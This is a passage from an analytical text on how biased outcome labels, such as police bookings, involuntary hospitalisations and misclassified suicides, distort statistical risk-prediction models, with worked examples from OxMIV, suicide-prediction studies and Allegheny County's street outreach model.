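A previous violent conviction was the strongest predictor, multiplying the odds by about five. At a threshold of 5% predicted risk, the tool found 62% of the people who went on to offend, and 11% of those it flagged went on to offend. The developers recommend it mainly for identifying people at low risk.

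Later studies tested OxMIV against broader outcomes. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) tested it in England on people assessed by early-psychosis services in two counties. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* (Lamsma, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested it in the Netherlands, using interviews with patients as well as clinical notes.

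| Country | Outcome | Follow-up | Patients with the outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Violent offence leading to conviction | 1 year | 1.4% | 0.89 |
| England | Police record of a violent offence, or health record of violence involving a weapon or injury | 1 year | 11% | 0.75 |
| Netherlands | Physical abuse of another person | 3 years | 9% | 0.67 |

The fall in AUC can't all be due to the label, because the English and Dutch patients were also much younger on average than the Swedish patients, and more of them were men. But the probabilities were clearly tied to the original label. In England the unadjusted tool predicted 18 violent patients for every 100 that the researchers found, and they had to raise its baseline risk to make the figures match. The Dutch researchers also had to recalibrate the tool because it underestimated individual patients' risks.

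Of the 131 violent patients in the English study, 55 were identified as violent only in police records, 43 in both police and health records, and 33 only in health records. A developer using only police data would have labelled a quarter of these patients 0. Some violence never reaches the police because it happens on a hospital ward, so a patient's chance of being labelled 1 in police data depends partly on whether they were in hospital at the time.

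## Death as a label

Death has two advantages as an outcome label. It doesn't depend on somebody deciding to step in, as jail bookings and involuntary hospitalisations do, and officials register nearly all deaths. But people die for many reasons. In the Allegheny street model's training data, 14% of people were 65 or older. A model trained on deaths from any cause would rank many of them among those at highest risk, along with younger people who have cancer or heart failure, whatever their mental health.

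Developers can avoid this by counting only suicides or overdoses. They then rely on a coroner or medical examiner, who investigates sudden deaths, to decide the cause. Counting a single cause also labels every other death 0. In the street model only a fatal overdose counts, so a homeless man who dies of an untreated infection early in the year, before any booking, commitment or shelter contact, has a 0 for all four outcomes.

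### Suicides recorded as something else

An official who suspects suicide needs strong evidence to record it, such as a note, a psychiatric history or a reliable witness. Without such evidence, the official may record an accident or an "injury of undetermined intent". Rockett, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, examined 105,946 American deaths from 2003 to 2005 recorded as either suicide or undetermined, and treated the undetermined deaths as suicides that may have been misclassified. The figures in the last column of the table are adjusted for age, sex, education, method and whether the death certificate mentions a psychiatric condition.

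| Group | Suicides | Undetermined deaths | Undetermined per 100 suicides | Adjusted odds of "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80,235 | 10,962 | 13.7 | 1 |
| Black | 5,707 | 1,856 | 32.5 | 2.38 |
| Hispanic | 6,276 | 910 | 14.5 | 1.17 |

Differences in evidence probably explain some of this. In data from fewer than 20 states, 31% of White people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black and 21% of Hispanic people. Death certificates mentioned a psychiatric condition in 7.0% of White suicides and 3.2% of Black ones, and deaths without such a mention had about three times the odds of being ruled undetermined. People who never got treatment also leave less evidence for investigators. Rockett and colleagues cite a Tennessee study of people on Medicaid whose deaths were suicides or possible suicides, in which 51% of the White people but only 29% of the Black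 people had used prescribed antidepressants in the year before death.

The method of death matters far more than any of these factors. The odds of an undetermined ruling were 46 times as high for poisoning and other methods that the researchers call "less active" as for shooting, hanging, cutting or jumping.

Rockett and colleagues concluded that poor data might explain much of the gap between Black and White suicide rates, but undetermined deaths alone can't. The recorded rates were 13.5 per 100,000 for White people and 5.3 for Black people, a ratio of about 2.5. Counting every undetermined death as a suicide would raise the rates to about 15.3 and 7.0, still a ratio of about 2.2. Some of these deaths probably weren't suicides. Among Black people, 62% of undetermined deaths but only 36% of suicides were at ages 35 to 54, which could mean that many of the undetermined deaths were accidental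 overdoses.

*Intersecting harms*, an article on firearm suicide among young people, reports that Rockett and colleagues found Black people's suicides more likely than White people's to be misclassified as accidents or homicides. *How many people die by suicide each year?*, a systematic review, cites an estimate for 1999 to 2002 in which adding undetermined deaths raises the suicide rate by 18.7% for Black men and 34.3% for Black women. The estimate assumes that every undetermined death was a suicide.

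Investigators' written accounts may help to identify likely suicides among undetermined deaths. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a 2022 study by Nusrat Rahman and colleagues, who trained text-analysis programs on accounts from 37 states. Training on race-specific accounts made the programs much better at finding likely suicides among Black people's undetermined deaths, so that they performed about as well as they did for White people.

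### What a suicide model learns from these records

Suppose two groups of 100,000 patients each have 20 suicides in a year, and officials record 18 of them as suicides in one group and 12 in the other. If the features reveal group membership, a model trained on the records will predict about two-thirds as much risk for the second group as for the first, although the real risk is equal.

A model can go wrong in a similar way without any information about race. Investigators treat a psychiatric history as evidence of suicide, and developers use the same history as a feature. If two men in equal distress take the same fatal dose, an official may record a suicide for the one diagnosed with depression and an undetermined death for the one who never saw a psychiatrist. A model trained on such records will overestimate how much a diagnosis raises the risk of suicide, because the diagnosis also makes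 the label more likely. It will then underestimate the risk for undiagnosed people, whom an outreach team particularly wants to find.

The county's overdose label mostly avoids this problem. It requires a finding that the person died of an overdose and doesn't specify intent, so it should include accidents, suicides and undetermined cases. The examiner still has to decide whether drugs caused the death, but toxicology can help.

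### Rare events and precision

Overdose deaths are too rare for a model to be right about most of the people it selects. The base rate in the county's training data is 0.064% (338 deaths). The 1,000 people the model ranked highest died at 52 times that rate, which was still only 33 deaths. The other 967 are labelled 0, though many of them may have been just as ill. Two people can have the same 3% risk, and one dies because nobody was there with naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

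Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, sets out the arithmetic for tools that predict violent re-arrest. Let π be the base rate, and let LR, the likelihood ratio, be how many times more likely the model is to select a person who will have the event than a person who won't. Then

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

The overdose model selected 9.8% of the people who died and 0.18% of the people who didn't, so its likelihood ratio (LR) is about 54, and the formula gives a 3.3% death rate among the people selected. For half of them to die, the LR would have to be about 1,570. Pollanen puts the LR of current pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6, but those tools compare people who have all been arrested, while the county's comparison group includes many people at almost no risk.

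Pollanen is concerned with detention, which would be indefensible on a 3% chance of being right, but a 3% risk of death within a year may be ample reason to offer someone a nurse and a place to live. At that level of risk, though, an agency learns little about a model from whether any particular person on its list died.

### The overdose model's calibration

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also reports each model's calibration slope, which compares rises in predicted risk with rises in actual deaths or other events. A slope of 1 is ideal. The involuntary hospitalisation, jail and shelter models have slopes between 0.99 and 1.00, but the overdose model has a slope of 0.83, so the model overestimates risk. If the county fitted a straight line, as the near-zero intercept suggests, about 3.3% of people with an average predicted risk of 4% would die.

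The county blames the small number of deaths. The model has 116 features, or about one for every three deaths, and 880 decision trees, each up to 20 splits deep. A model this flexible can fit peculiarities of the individual people who died that don't recur in others.

This is why the county reduced the model's weight in the composite score. Miscalibration alone wouldn't justify the reduction, because the composite uses ranks, which miscalibration need not affect. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help either. Pollanen proves that it can correct the probabilities but can't improve a model's ability to tell people apart. The overdose model ranks people slightly better overall than the involuntary hospitalisation model, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.88.

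The better argument for caution is that the list draws on the very top of the ranking, where precision is estimated from few deaths. There were 33 deaths among the top 1,000 people, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 4.6%. The estimates by race are even less certain. Precision was 4.6% for non-White people and 3.0% for White people, but the first figure is based on 8 deaths, and with 5 it would have been 2.9%.

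The model also did not learn mainly from people like the team's clients. Everyone on the referral list must have a record of homelessness, but the county's recall figures imply that only about 27 of the 338 people who died had one. Precision in the top 1,000 was 3.3% both for people with such a record and for people without one, but the figure for those with a record is based on 7 deaths.

### Suicide prediction by race in 2021

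Over a short period, suicide is rarer than any of the street model's outcomes. In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues used records of nearly 14 million outpatient mental-health visits in seven American health systems to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit. They trained two models on a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. In the whole dataset, 768 people died by suicide within 90 days of a visit, and 3,143 visits fell within that period before a suicide.

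The table shows results for four groups from the logistic regression, the simpler of the two models. The AUC for Black patients comes from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.83 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.60 |
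| No race or ethnicity recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.64 |

Predictions for Hispanic and Asian patients were about as good as for White patients. The 10% of visits with the highest scores included 62% of the visits followed by suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race and 10% among Black patients.

The AUC of 0.78 for Black patients is much better than a recall of 10% would suggest. AUC measures how well the model ranks Black patients against each other, while recall also depends on the cutoff for flagging a visit, which was the same for everyone. The recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was about a fifth of the rate after White patients' visits, and the models used demographic features, so few Black patients' scores would have reached the cutoff even if the model had ranked them correctly. The model ranked American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly,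 though this result is based on very few deaths.

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists misfiled suicides among the possible causes, along with poorer access to care and missed diagnoses. Based on Rockett and colleagues' counts, undetermined deaths could account for only a small part of a fivefold difference. It is unknown how much suicides misfiled as accidents would add. The estimates are also uncertain, because the plausible range for the 10% is 0% to 23%, and the 65 visits by Black patients would represent only about 16 people at the overall average of four visits per person.

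### Retests and newer models

Health systems were starting to use different models from the ones in that study. Kaiser Permanente's clinics used a model that predicted self-harm or suicide attempts, and the institute reported that an audit of the version in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. Attempts are much more common than deaths, which gives a developer more positive labels to learn from. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide*, a study of similar data, an attempt followed 0.65% of mental-health visits within 90 days and a suicide death followed 0.023%, a ratio of about 28 to 1.

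Changing the label can also change which groups look most at risk. Papini and colleagues tested a model that predicts suicide attempts at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, where American Indian and Alaska Native patients had the highest attempt rate of any group, 19.3 per 1,000 visits against 6.5 overall (Healio, 2023). In Coley and colleagues' data, American Indian and Alaska Native patients had a lower suicide rate than White patients. The two studies cover different health systems, so the label may not be the only reason for the difference.

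A model that predicts suicide attempts in one health system may fail in another. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied models from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, to 755,322 visits at a Massachusetts health system. The AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental-health clinics. Retraining on local data raised the AUC to as much as 0.76 in primary care and 0.92 in mental-health clinics. However, the researchers divided the data by visit, so the same patient's visits could be in both the training and the test data, which probably inflated the retrained models' results.

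The test data included too few Black patients who had attempted suicide to settle the question of race. There was only one in primary care and twelve in mental-health clinics, and some models identified none of them. The dataset also had too few suicide deaths to model. Only 43 of the 755,322 visits were followed by suicide within 90 days, and none of those 43 were in the primary-care test data.

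Results for American Indian patients are more encouraging. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) tested a model built with records from an Indian Health Service facility in the American south-west, with attempts and deaths combined as the label. The model's AUC was 0.83. A network model trained elsewhere had already reached 0.81 there. The 5% of emergency visits with the highest scores included 43% of those followed by an attempt or death, compared with 18% for the screening questionnaire in use. Precision was 3.5%, and 102 of 26,896 visits had the outcome. These AUCs are far above the 0.60 in Coley and colleagues' study, but the label, patients and records all differ, so the improvement can't be attributed to the label alone.

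The US Department of Veterans Affairs still predicts suicide deaths. In 2025 it launched REACH VET 2.0, a new version of its model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* reports that the developers used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, and that the model performs equitably across demographic groups. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the department removed race and ethnicity as features and added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Removing race stops the model from using it directly, but the training data still label undetermined deaths as 0, the same as deaths that were not suicides.

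Using a narrower cause of death as the label might make a model fairer. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model of firearm suicides with a model of suicides by any method, and the firearm model was fairer by sex and by race and ethnicity at every threshold. This may be because officials seldom leave the intent of a shooting undetermined, though some firearm suicides may be recorded as homicides.

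Predicting death is hardest among people who are already very ill. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* describes a recent model with an AUC of 0.62 for men and 0.56 for women, not far above chance. Many developers don't publish enough to show how well their models perform for different racial groups. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans*, found that 20 of 32 studies didn't report the racial make-up of their samples.

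### A community model applied in two jails

*Adults Recently Released from Jail Account for One in Five Adult Suicides* (Psychiatric News, 2024) reports that people released from jail within the past year have nearly nine times the suicide risk of people who have never been in jail. Jails usually screen new arrivals by asking them questions in a busy booking area, where few want to talk about suicide. *Piloting a Suicide Risk Screening in Jails* (Comartin, Victor and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to test whether the Mental Health Research Network's model could do better than this screening, using the health records of about 6,000 people booked into two jails in a Midwestern state between September 2021 and February 2022.

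The jails supply names and dates of birth, which the state health department uses to find each person's Medicaid claims and death record. The model calculates a score from five years of claims before the booking. The researchers count a suicide attempt if a later claim has a diagnosis code for self-harm, and a suicide if the death record gives self-inflicted injury or injury of undetermined intent as the cause. Including undetermined deaths should catch some misclassified suicides, but among people leaving jail it will probably also add accidental overdoses.

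The researchers drop anyone who isn't in the Medicaid data, a precaution that Allegheny County also took with parts of its housing score. But they count anyone without a death record as alive, so a misspelt name could cause a suicide to be labelled 0. The plan also requests death records only from March 2022 onwards, so someone booked in September 2021 who was released and died by suicide that November would be labelled 0.

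*Comparing a Machine Learning Algorithm to Two Jails' Practice-As-Usual for Identifying Suicide* (Kheibari, Victor and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, which cover 3,823 people and use suicide attempts alone as the outcome. The jails' questions flagged 1,136 people, of whom 2.8% had a recorded attempt within 90 days. The model flagged 704, of whom 5.1% did. The reported likelihood ratios, 1.8 for the questions and 3.3 for the model, imply that about 60 people had a recorded attempt, so the model flagged roughly three in five of them and the questions about half.

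Suicide deaths could hardly have served as the outcome in a group this size, because at nine times the national rate of 14 per 100,000, about five of the 3,823 people would die by suicide in a year. Suicide attempts are common enough to use as the outcome, but one appears in the Medicaid data only if the person got treatment and a clinician coded the injury as self-harm, so someone who survived an overdose alone and told nobody is labelled as not having made an attempt.

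## How unequal recording changes the scores

Hospital, jail and death records all miss some ill people more often than others. A short formula gives the effect on a model's scores.

### From need to score

Among people with the same values for every feature a model uses, let p be the chance that a person has the underlying need, such as a severe psychiatric crisis in the coming year. Let a be the recording rate, the chance that someone with the need has the recorded event, and let b be the chance that someone without the need has the recorded event.

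A person can end up with a label of 1 in two ways. With probability p they have the need, and the event then enters the records with probability a, which contributes a × p. With probability 1 − p they do not have the need, and the event enters the records with probability b, which contributes b × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

P(label = 1) = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

A model trained on the label estimates this chance. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, it would output b + (a − b)p, although the agency wanted p. Someone who certainly has no need would score b, someone who certainly has a need would score a, and everyone else would fall in between.

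Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general form of this formula in which a and b can differ from person to person, assuming that a is always larger than b. If the two were equal, everyone would score b whatever their need, so the label would carry no information about need. Anyone who knew a and b could calculate p as (score − b) / (a − b), but neither can be worked out from the label alone.

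### Equal need, unequal scores

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and half the people in each group have a crisis during the year. Hospitals and police record 60% of the crises in group A and 30% of those in group B. In both groups, 1% of the people without a crisis have a recorded event anyway. Group A has 300 + 5 = 305 people labelled 1 and group B has 150 + 5 = 155, so the best prediction of the label, given only a person's group, is 0.305 for everyone in group A and 0.155 for everyone in group B. An agency that helps everyone scoring at least 0.2 selects all of group A and nobody from group B.

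The table adds group C, where real crises are recorded as completely as in group A, but a quarter of the people without a crisis also have a recorded event. The last row gives the chance of need at which a member of each group would reach the cut-off.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of need (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of recording, with need (a) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
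| Chance of recording, without need (b) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.305 | 0.155 | 0.425 |
| Chance of need that gives a score of 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.66 | none needed |

To be offered help by the agency, a member of group B must be about twice as likely to be in crisis as a member of group A. In group C, even someone with no chance of a crisis scores 0.25 and is selected. Someone in group C with a 10% chance of a crisis scores 0.285, more than someone in group A with a 45% chance, who scores about 0.28.

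When need is rare, a small change in b can change the scores more than a large change in a. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with 300 in crisis, the jail booked 60 of the 300 and 40 of the other 9,700, so a was 0.2 and b was about 0.004. If heavier policing raised b to 0.02, the jail would book about 194 people who were not in crisis. The average score would rise from 1.0% to 2.5% even if no one became more ill.

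Whether a booking belongs to a or b depends on what the agency is trying to detect. If it is trying to detect psychosis, a drug-possession booking of someone who isn't psychotic adds to b. Extra patrols usually raise both a and b, because officers also meet more of the people who are psychotic.

If the need is instead the offending itself, the formula can be simpler. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) assume that police never arrest anyone who has not offended, which sets b to zero and reduces the score to ap. They call this assumption implausible. Under it, if two groups offend equally often and police arrest one group's offenders twice as often, that group's scores are twice as high. Drug offences may come close to this case. The paper cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans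 to use or sell drugs, while police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate.

The paper also reanalyses data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Black defendants had a higher recorded rearrest rate than White defendants. The true reoffending rates would be equal if 12% of the White defendants had reoffended without being caught and police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended. This assumption is extreme, but arrest records can't show how far it is from the truth.

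### When the ranking survives

The model scores groups A and B differently only if its features help predict group membership. If they didn't, it would give everyone the average score of 0.23 and the agency would select both groups. Removing race from the features has this effect only if none of the remaining features predict group membership, and neighbourhood, hospital and past bookings often do.

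Within a group where a and b are the same for everyone, a higher chance of need always means a higher score, so the model ranks the group's members correctly. Menon and colleagues showed that the ranking also stays correct when error rates vary from person to person, provided the rates meet three conditions. They must depend on a person only through how likely that person is to have the need, they must be highest in borderline cases, and the rate of missed events minus the rate of false ones must not rise as need becomes more likely.

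Disagreements among doctors on the same shift may roughly meet these conditions, since doctors disagree mostly about borderline patients. Differences between hospitals, neighbourhoods or police forces violate them, because two equally ill people then have different chances of being recorded.

Allegheny County's street model converts each of its four predictions to a rank before adding them, but this doesn't correct the rank of someone the jail model places too low. Adding the four labels helps only if their errors offset one another, for example if police book a group too readily while hospitals commit it too rarely. Someone who avoids shelters and has no relatives to call the crisis hotline probably has low recording rates for both events, so both errors lower the composite score.

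### The same error in help and in coercion

In a supportive programme, people with low scores miss out on a place. At the cut-off of 0.2, a member of group B with a 60% chance of crisis is not offered a place, while a member of group A with a 35% chance is offered one. The cost model put Black patients at this disadvantage when health systems used it to choose patients for extra care.

If police use the same scores to decide whom to watch, or a judge uses them to decide whom to detain, the low recording rate protects group B. Group A comes under surveillance at half the level of need that group B does, and everyone in group C comes under surveillance, including people with no need at all. In a supportive programme, group C's high scores would have brought its members extra offers of help and left fewer for the other groups. The same statistical error therefore harms different people depending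 on how an agency uses the scores.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the Street Stabilization Team does street outreach without waiting for people to enrol. It brings food, wound care and naloxone, and it can start psychiatric medication in the field, including long-acting injections. If someone refuses, the team keeps making contact, though it may pause after several months without a response. A person who is ill and alone may welcome this persistence, but someone the model selected because police often book people on their street may find it intrusive.

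Outreach can also raise later recording rates, because the street model's shelter label includes contact with outreach teams. If the county counts the new team's visits, being on the list will make a person more likely to have the event that the model predicts.

### How absence from the records becomes a 0

A label of 0 can mean that no event happened, that one happened elsewhere, or that one happened and nobody recorded it. The recording rate a is therefore the probability that need leads to an event, multiplied by the probability that the event reaches the agency's database. If need leads to an event 60% of the time in both groups, but half of group B's events happen in another county, group B's recording rate is 0.3, as in the example.

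The problem is clearest for jail bookings, because the street model counts only those at Allegheny County Jail. A man arrested in a neighbouring county in August 2024 has a 0 for jail, the same as someone who was never arrested. So does a woman who moved to Ohio in July and went to jail there. People who move often will have more of these false zeros, and a model that can recognise them from their features will underestimate their risk of jail.

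People who arrive from elsewhere have the opposite problem. The county warns that its data may omit recent arrivals and people who have not used services, or include only part of their history. Someone with ten years of psychiatric admissions in another state starts with no local record. Many such arrivals were not in the training data because they had had no contact with local services. Once they use a shelter, the model can score them, but it does so as if they had no psychiatric history.

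Private insurance distorts the features more than the labels. The county may not have records of privately insured treatment, except for care covered by the insurance arm of the hospital system UPMC. An upheld 302 petition probably reaches the county's records whoever pays, because the county runs the petition process. But a person's first 302 can then follow treatment that is missing from the database, and the model learns that people with no recorded treatment sometimes have crises.

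Where a feature had no value, such as "days since the last stay" for someone with no recorded inpatient stay, the developers entered 0 and added a second feature marking the value as missing. This marker distinguishes the 0 from a stay that ended today. But it is the same for a person who was never in hospital and a person whose stay another insurer paid for, so the model can't separate the two.

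Labels based on service use miss people who are homeless but don't use services. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) supports the earlier argument that such a label captures most of the county's homeless people by citing a one-day count in which 83% were in shelters. The true share is probably lower, because counters find people in shelters more easily than people in parked cars. Even if 83% is right, about one in six were outside shelters, and the Street Stabilization Team expects most of its clients to come from that group. The street model's label also counts meetings with outreach workers, but a person whom no worker has met still gets a 0.

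### Results by earlier contact

The county tested how well each model finds people with and without earlier events of the same kind. The table shows the results for the 1,000 people each model ranked highest. The totals in the third column are approximations based on the county's recall figures.

| Model and earlier record | Number in top 1,000 | People who had the event during the year | Share of the selected who had it | Recall |
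|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hospitalisation: past 302 | 968 | 900 | 34.7% | 37.6% |
| Involuntary hospitalisation: no past 302 | 32 | 1,600 | 34.4% | 0.7% |
| Jail: past booking | 982 | 3,400 | 62.3% | 17.9% |
| Jail: no past booking | 18 | 2,500 | 61.1% | 0.4% |
| Shelter or outreach: past homelessness | 1,000 | 1,300 | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| Shelter or outreach: no past homelessness | 0 | 1,200 | – | 0% |

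Almost two-thirds of the people who were involuntarily hospitalised during the year had no earlier 302 on record, and the model's top 1,000 included about 11 of them. The jail model also found about 11 of its 2,500. The monthly referral lists have the same pattern. Of 1,200 referrals, 1,132 had a past booking. The lists included 20.0% of cases among eligible people with a booking on record and 0.8% among those without one.

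Vajiac and colleagues' rental-assistance model has a similar weakness. Each month it selects the 100 tenants facing eviction with the highest predicted risk of using homelessness services within a year. Its selections included 55% of the previously homeless tenants who used the services again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. Its best predictor was days since a person was last homeless. Ranking tenants by that number alone gave a precision of 15%, compared with 20% for the full model. Under the county's existing process, by contrast, more than 80% of the people who received rental assistance in one period had no record of homelessness.

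### Two readings of the same table

On the first reading, the models are right. Schizophrenia and addiction last for years, and a person who was dangerously ill in 2022 is more likely than other people to be dangerously ill in 2024. The county's figures support this. Doctors examine about 4,800 petitions a year, so at most 24,000 people can have been the subject of one in five years. At least 3.7% of them had an upheld 302 in the following year, against about 0.3% of everyone else. A model that ignored this more than tenfold difference would predict poorly, and 1,600 first cases among half a million people are hard for any model to find.

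On the second reading, the models identify people whom institutions already watch. After one 302, relatives know the hotline, police know the address and the next doctor can read about the earlier commitment. Some hospitals try to send returning patients to the same doctor, so a patient who first saw a strict doctor may see that doctor again. An open court case can lead to further bookings. Each of these makes people with a history more likely to be recorded again, whatever their state of mind.

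The formula shows why the county's test can't distinguish between the readings. Suppose b is zero, and 30% of people with a past 302 and 10% of otherwise similar people without one have an upheld 302 next year. Both rows of the next table produce exactly these figures.

| | Need, with a past 302 | Recording rate, with a past 302 | Need, without one | Recording rate, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
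| Past crises predict later ones | 60% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Past contact raises recording | 40% | 75% | 40% | 25% |

Ranking people with a past 302 higher is correct in the first row, but in the second it takes places from people who are just as ill. Both may well be partly true, because a past 302 can indicate illness and also attract attention. The similar precision for people with and without a past 302 (34.7% and 34.4%) doesn't show which row is closer to the truth, because precision also counts only recorded events.

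### A test with blood samples

Separating the readings requires a measure of need that does not depend on past contact. General medicine has one in the blood tests from UK Biobank, a research study that tested all participants when they joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood results of 186,449 participants with their medical records.

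They then trained one model to predict recorded diagnoses and another to predict the blood results from the same features. They used each model to select 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing.

| Blood result in the range for | Of these people, share with no diagnosis or treatment on record | Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on records |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 26% |
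| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 29% |

The blood tests let the researchers measure the recording rate directly. Among people with blood tests in the diabetic range, features such as age and recent visits to a doctor predicted who already had a record. Only 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance had one, compared with 98% of the tenth with the highest. Some of this is circular, since people see doctors more often after a diagnosis. But even among people who had no record at the start, those with a recent test for anaemia were more likely to get a diagnosis or treatment within five years, and adjusting for severity barely changed this. For anaemia at least, earlier contact raises the chance of recording among equally ill people, which supports the second reading.

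The direction of the errors differed between diseases. For diabetes, the model trained on records found 32% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood found 89%. The model trained on blood selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, of whom about 3% had blood results in the diabetes range. Part of the gap may come from the blood test, which can give higher results in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar. For anaemia, non-white participants and people from the poorest areas were more likely than others to have the condition on record. An agency therefore can't assume that records understate need in every disadvantaged group.

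Later records were also a poor way to compare the models. For anaemia, the model that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying people whose blood tests already showed anaemia. Allegheny County evaluates its models against later records, so its tests could favour such a model without anyone noticing.

### What an equivalent test would need in psychiatry

No blood test detects psychosis, but clinicians could rate its severity without seeing a person's records. They would need to assess people whom neither the model nor a colleague had selected, such as a random sample from a street count. The county could then follow everyone for a year and compare recording rates among equally ill people with and without a past 302. If the rates were 60% and 30%, as in groups A and B, a study would need about 42 severely ill people with a past 302 and 42 without to have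 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40% and 30%, it would need about 360 of each, more than a pilot team for 20 to 30 clients is likely to meet.

In a smaller check in October 2025, the county showed outreach workers the 30 people with the highest composite scores. The workers knew 19 of them and thought 10 of those were a good fit for the team. They judged the other nine unsuitable because they were already using services that the model's filters had not excluded. The county takes the 11 people the workers didn't know as a sign that the model adds people whom providers would miss. That may be right, but nobody assessed those 11, and a review of only high-scoring people can't find ill people with low scores.

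Provider referrals could also provide evidence of unequal recording. The county expects 60% to 70% of the people referred to appear on the model's list. The rest are people whom a nurse or crisis worker considers very ill but the model ranks lower. If the team's psychiatrist found them as ill as the people on the list, their records probably understate their illness. This check would still miss anyone whom no worker has met.

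### When more features make the scores worse

When the label is biased, adding a feature can worsen predictions of need, as in the earlier example of neighbourhood and arrests. In the published version of their paper (2024), Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact condition for when this happens.

Let Y be the need, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that a developer may add. Let S be the score from a perfect model of the label that uses both X and Z. Adding Z changes the model's average squared error in predicting need by

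E[Var(S | X)] − 2 E[Cov(S, Y | X)].

The first term, which is never negative, measures how far adding Z moves the scores of people whose other inputs are the same. The covariance in the second term measures whether those scores move in the direction of need. Adding Z reduces the error only if twice the covariance is larger than the first term. If the covariance is zero or negative and Z moves any scores, the error grows.

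Groups A and B are the simplest case. Without group membership as a feature, the model gives everyone a score of 0.23. Adding it raises one group's score by 0.075 to 0.305 and lowers the other's by the same amount to 0.155. Need is the same in both groups, so the covariance between the score change and need is zero. The average squared error against need therefore rises by 0.075², or about 0.006, even though the model now predicts the label better.

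Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler test for models in which the score is linear in Z. A developer should leave Z out if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the label and with need have opposite signs.

In the arrest example, suppose that two men each have three past arrests. Police make one arrest for every two offences in the first man's neighbourhood and one for every ten in the second's, so the first man has probably committed about 6 offences and the second about 30. Each man's arrest count may also partly reflect chance, so a model that predicts next year's arrests moves his forecast some way towards his neighbourhood's average, which is higher where police arrest more people. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore raises the first man's score, although he has probably offended less.

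The researchers tested whether adding neighbourhood improved a model's predictions, using data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They used real rearrests as the label and simulated the unobserved offences. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The smaller model predicted offending better if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The larger model predicted it better if they offended sufficiently more. Because the offences were simulated, the results do not show which of these assumptions is true.

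Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic copy of the data from the study of the cost label. These data let them use a recorded measure of need instead of a simulated one. One model used 128 features on current health, and the other used 150 by adding past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

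Smaller models are not always better. The researchers prove that if the label differs from need only by random error unrelated to the features, extra features don't worsen predictions of need on average and generally improve them. A feature that affects recording can also be worth keeping if it is strongly related to need. Leaving race out of the diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on blood-test results would have caused nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss a screening from which they could expect to benefit.

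A past 302 is probably worth keeping in the street model. It is among the strongest signs of severe illness in the database, and dropping it would remove that information along with the effects of being watched. The jail model's counts of past criminal charges are harder to judge, since they may help to predict a booking mainly because police and courts already know the person. The county can calculate how each of the jail model's 326 features relates to later bookings, but it can't do the same for need without a separate measure of illness.

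## Fairness tests that use the same records

Before an agency uses a model, it usually checks whether the model treats groups equally. For a programme that offers help, the usual check is the sensitivity ratio, which is one group's recall divided by another's. If a model selected 8% of the women who went to jail and 10% of the men, the ratio for women relative to men is 0.8.

### The case for equal recall

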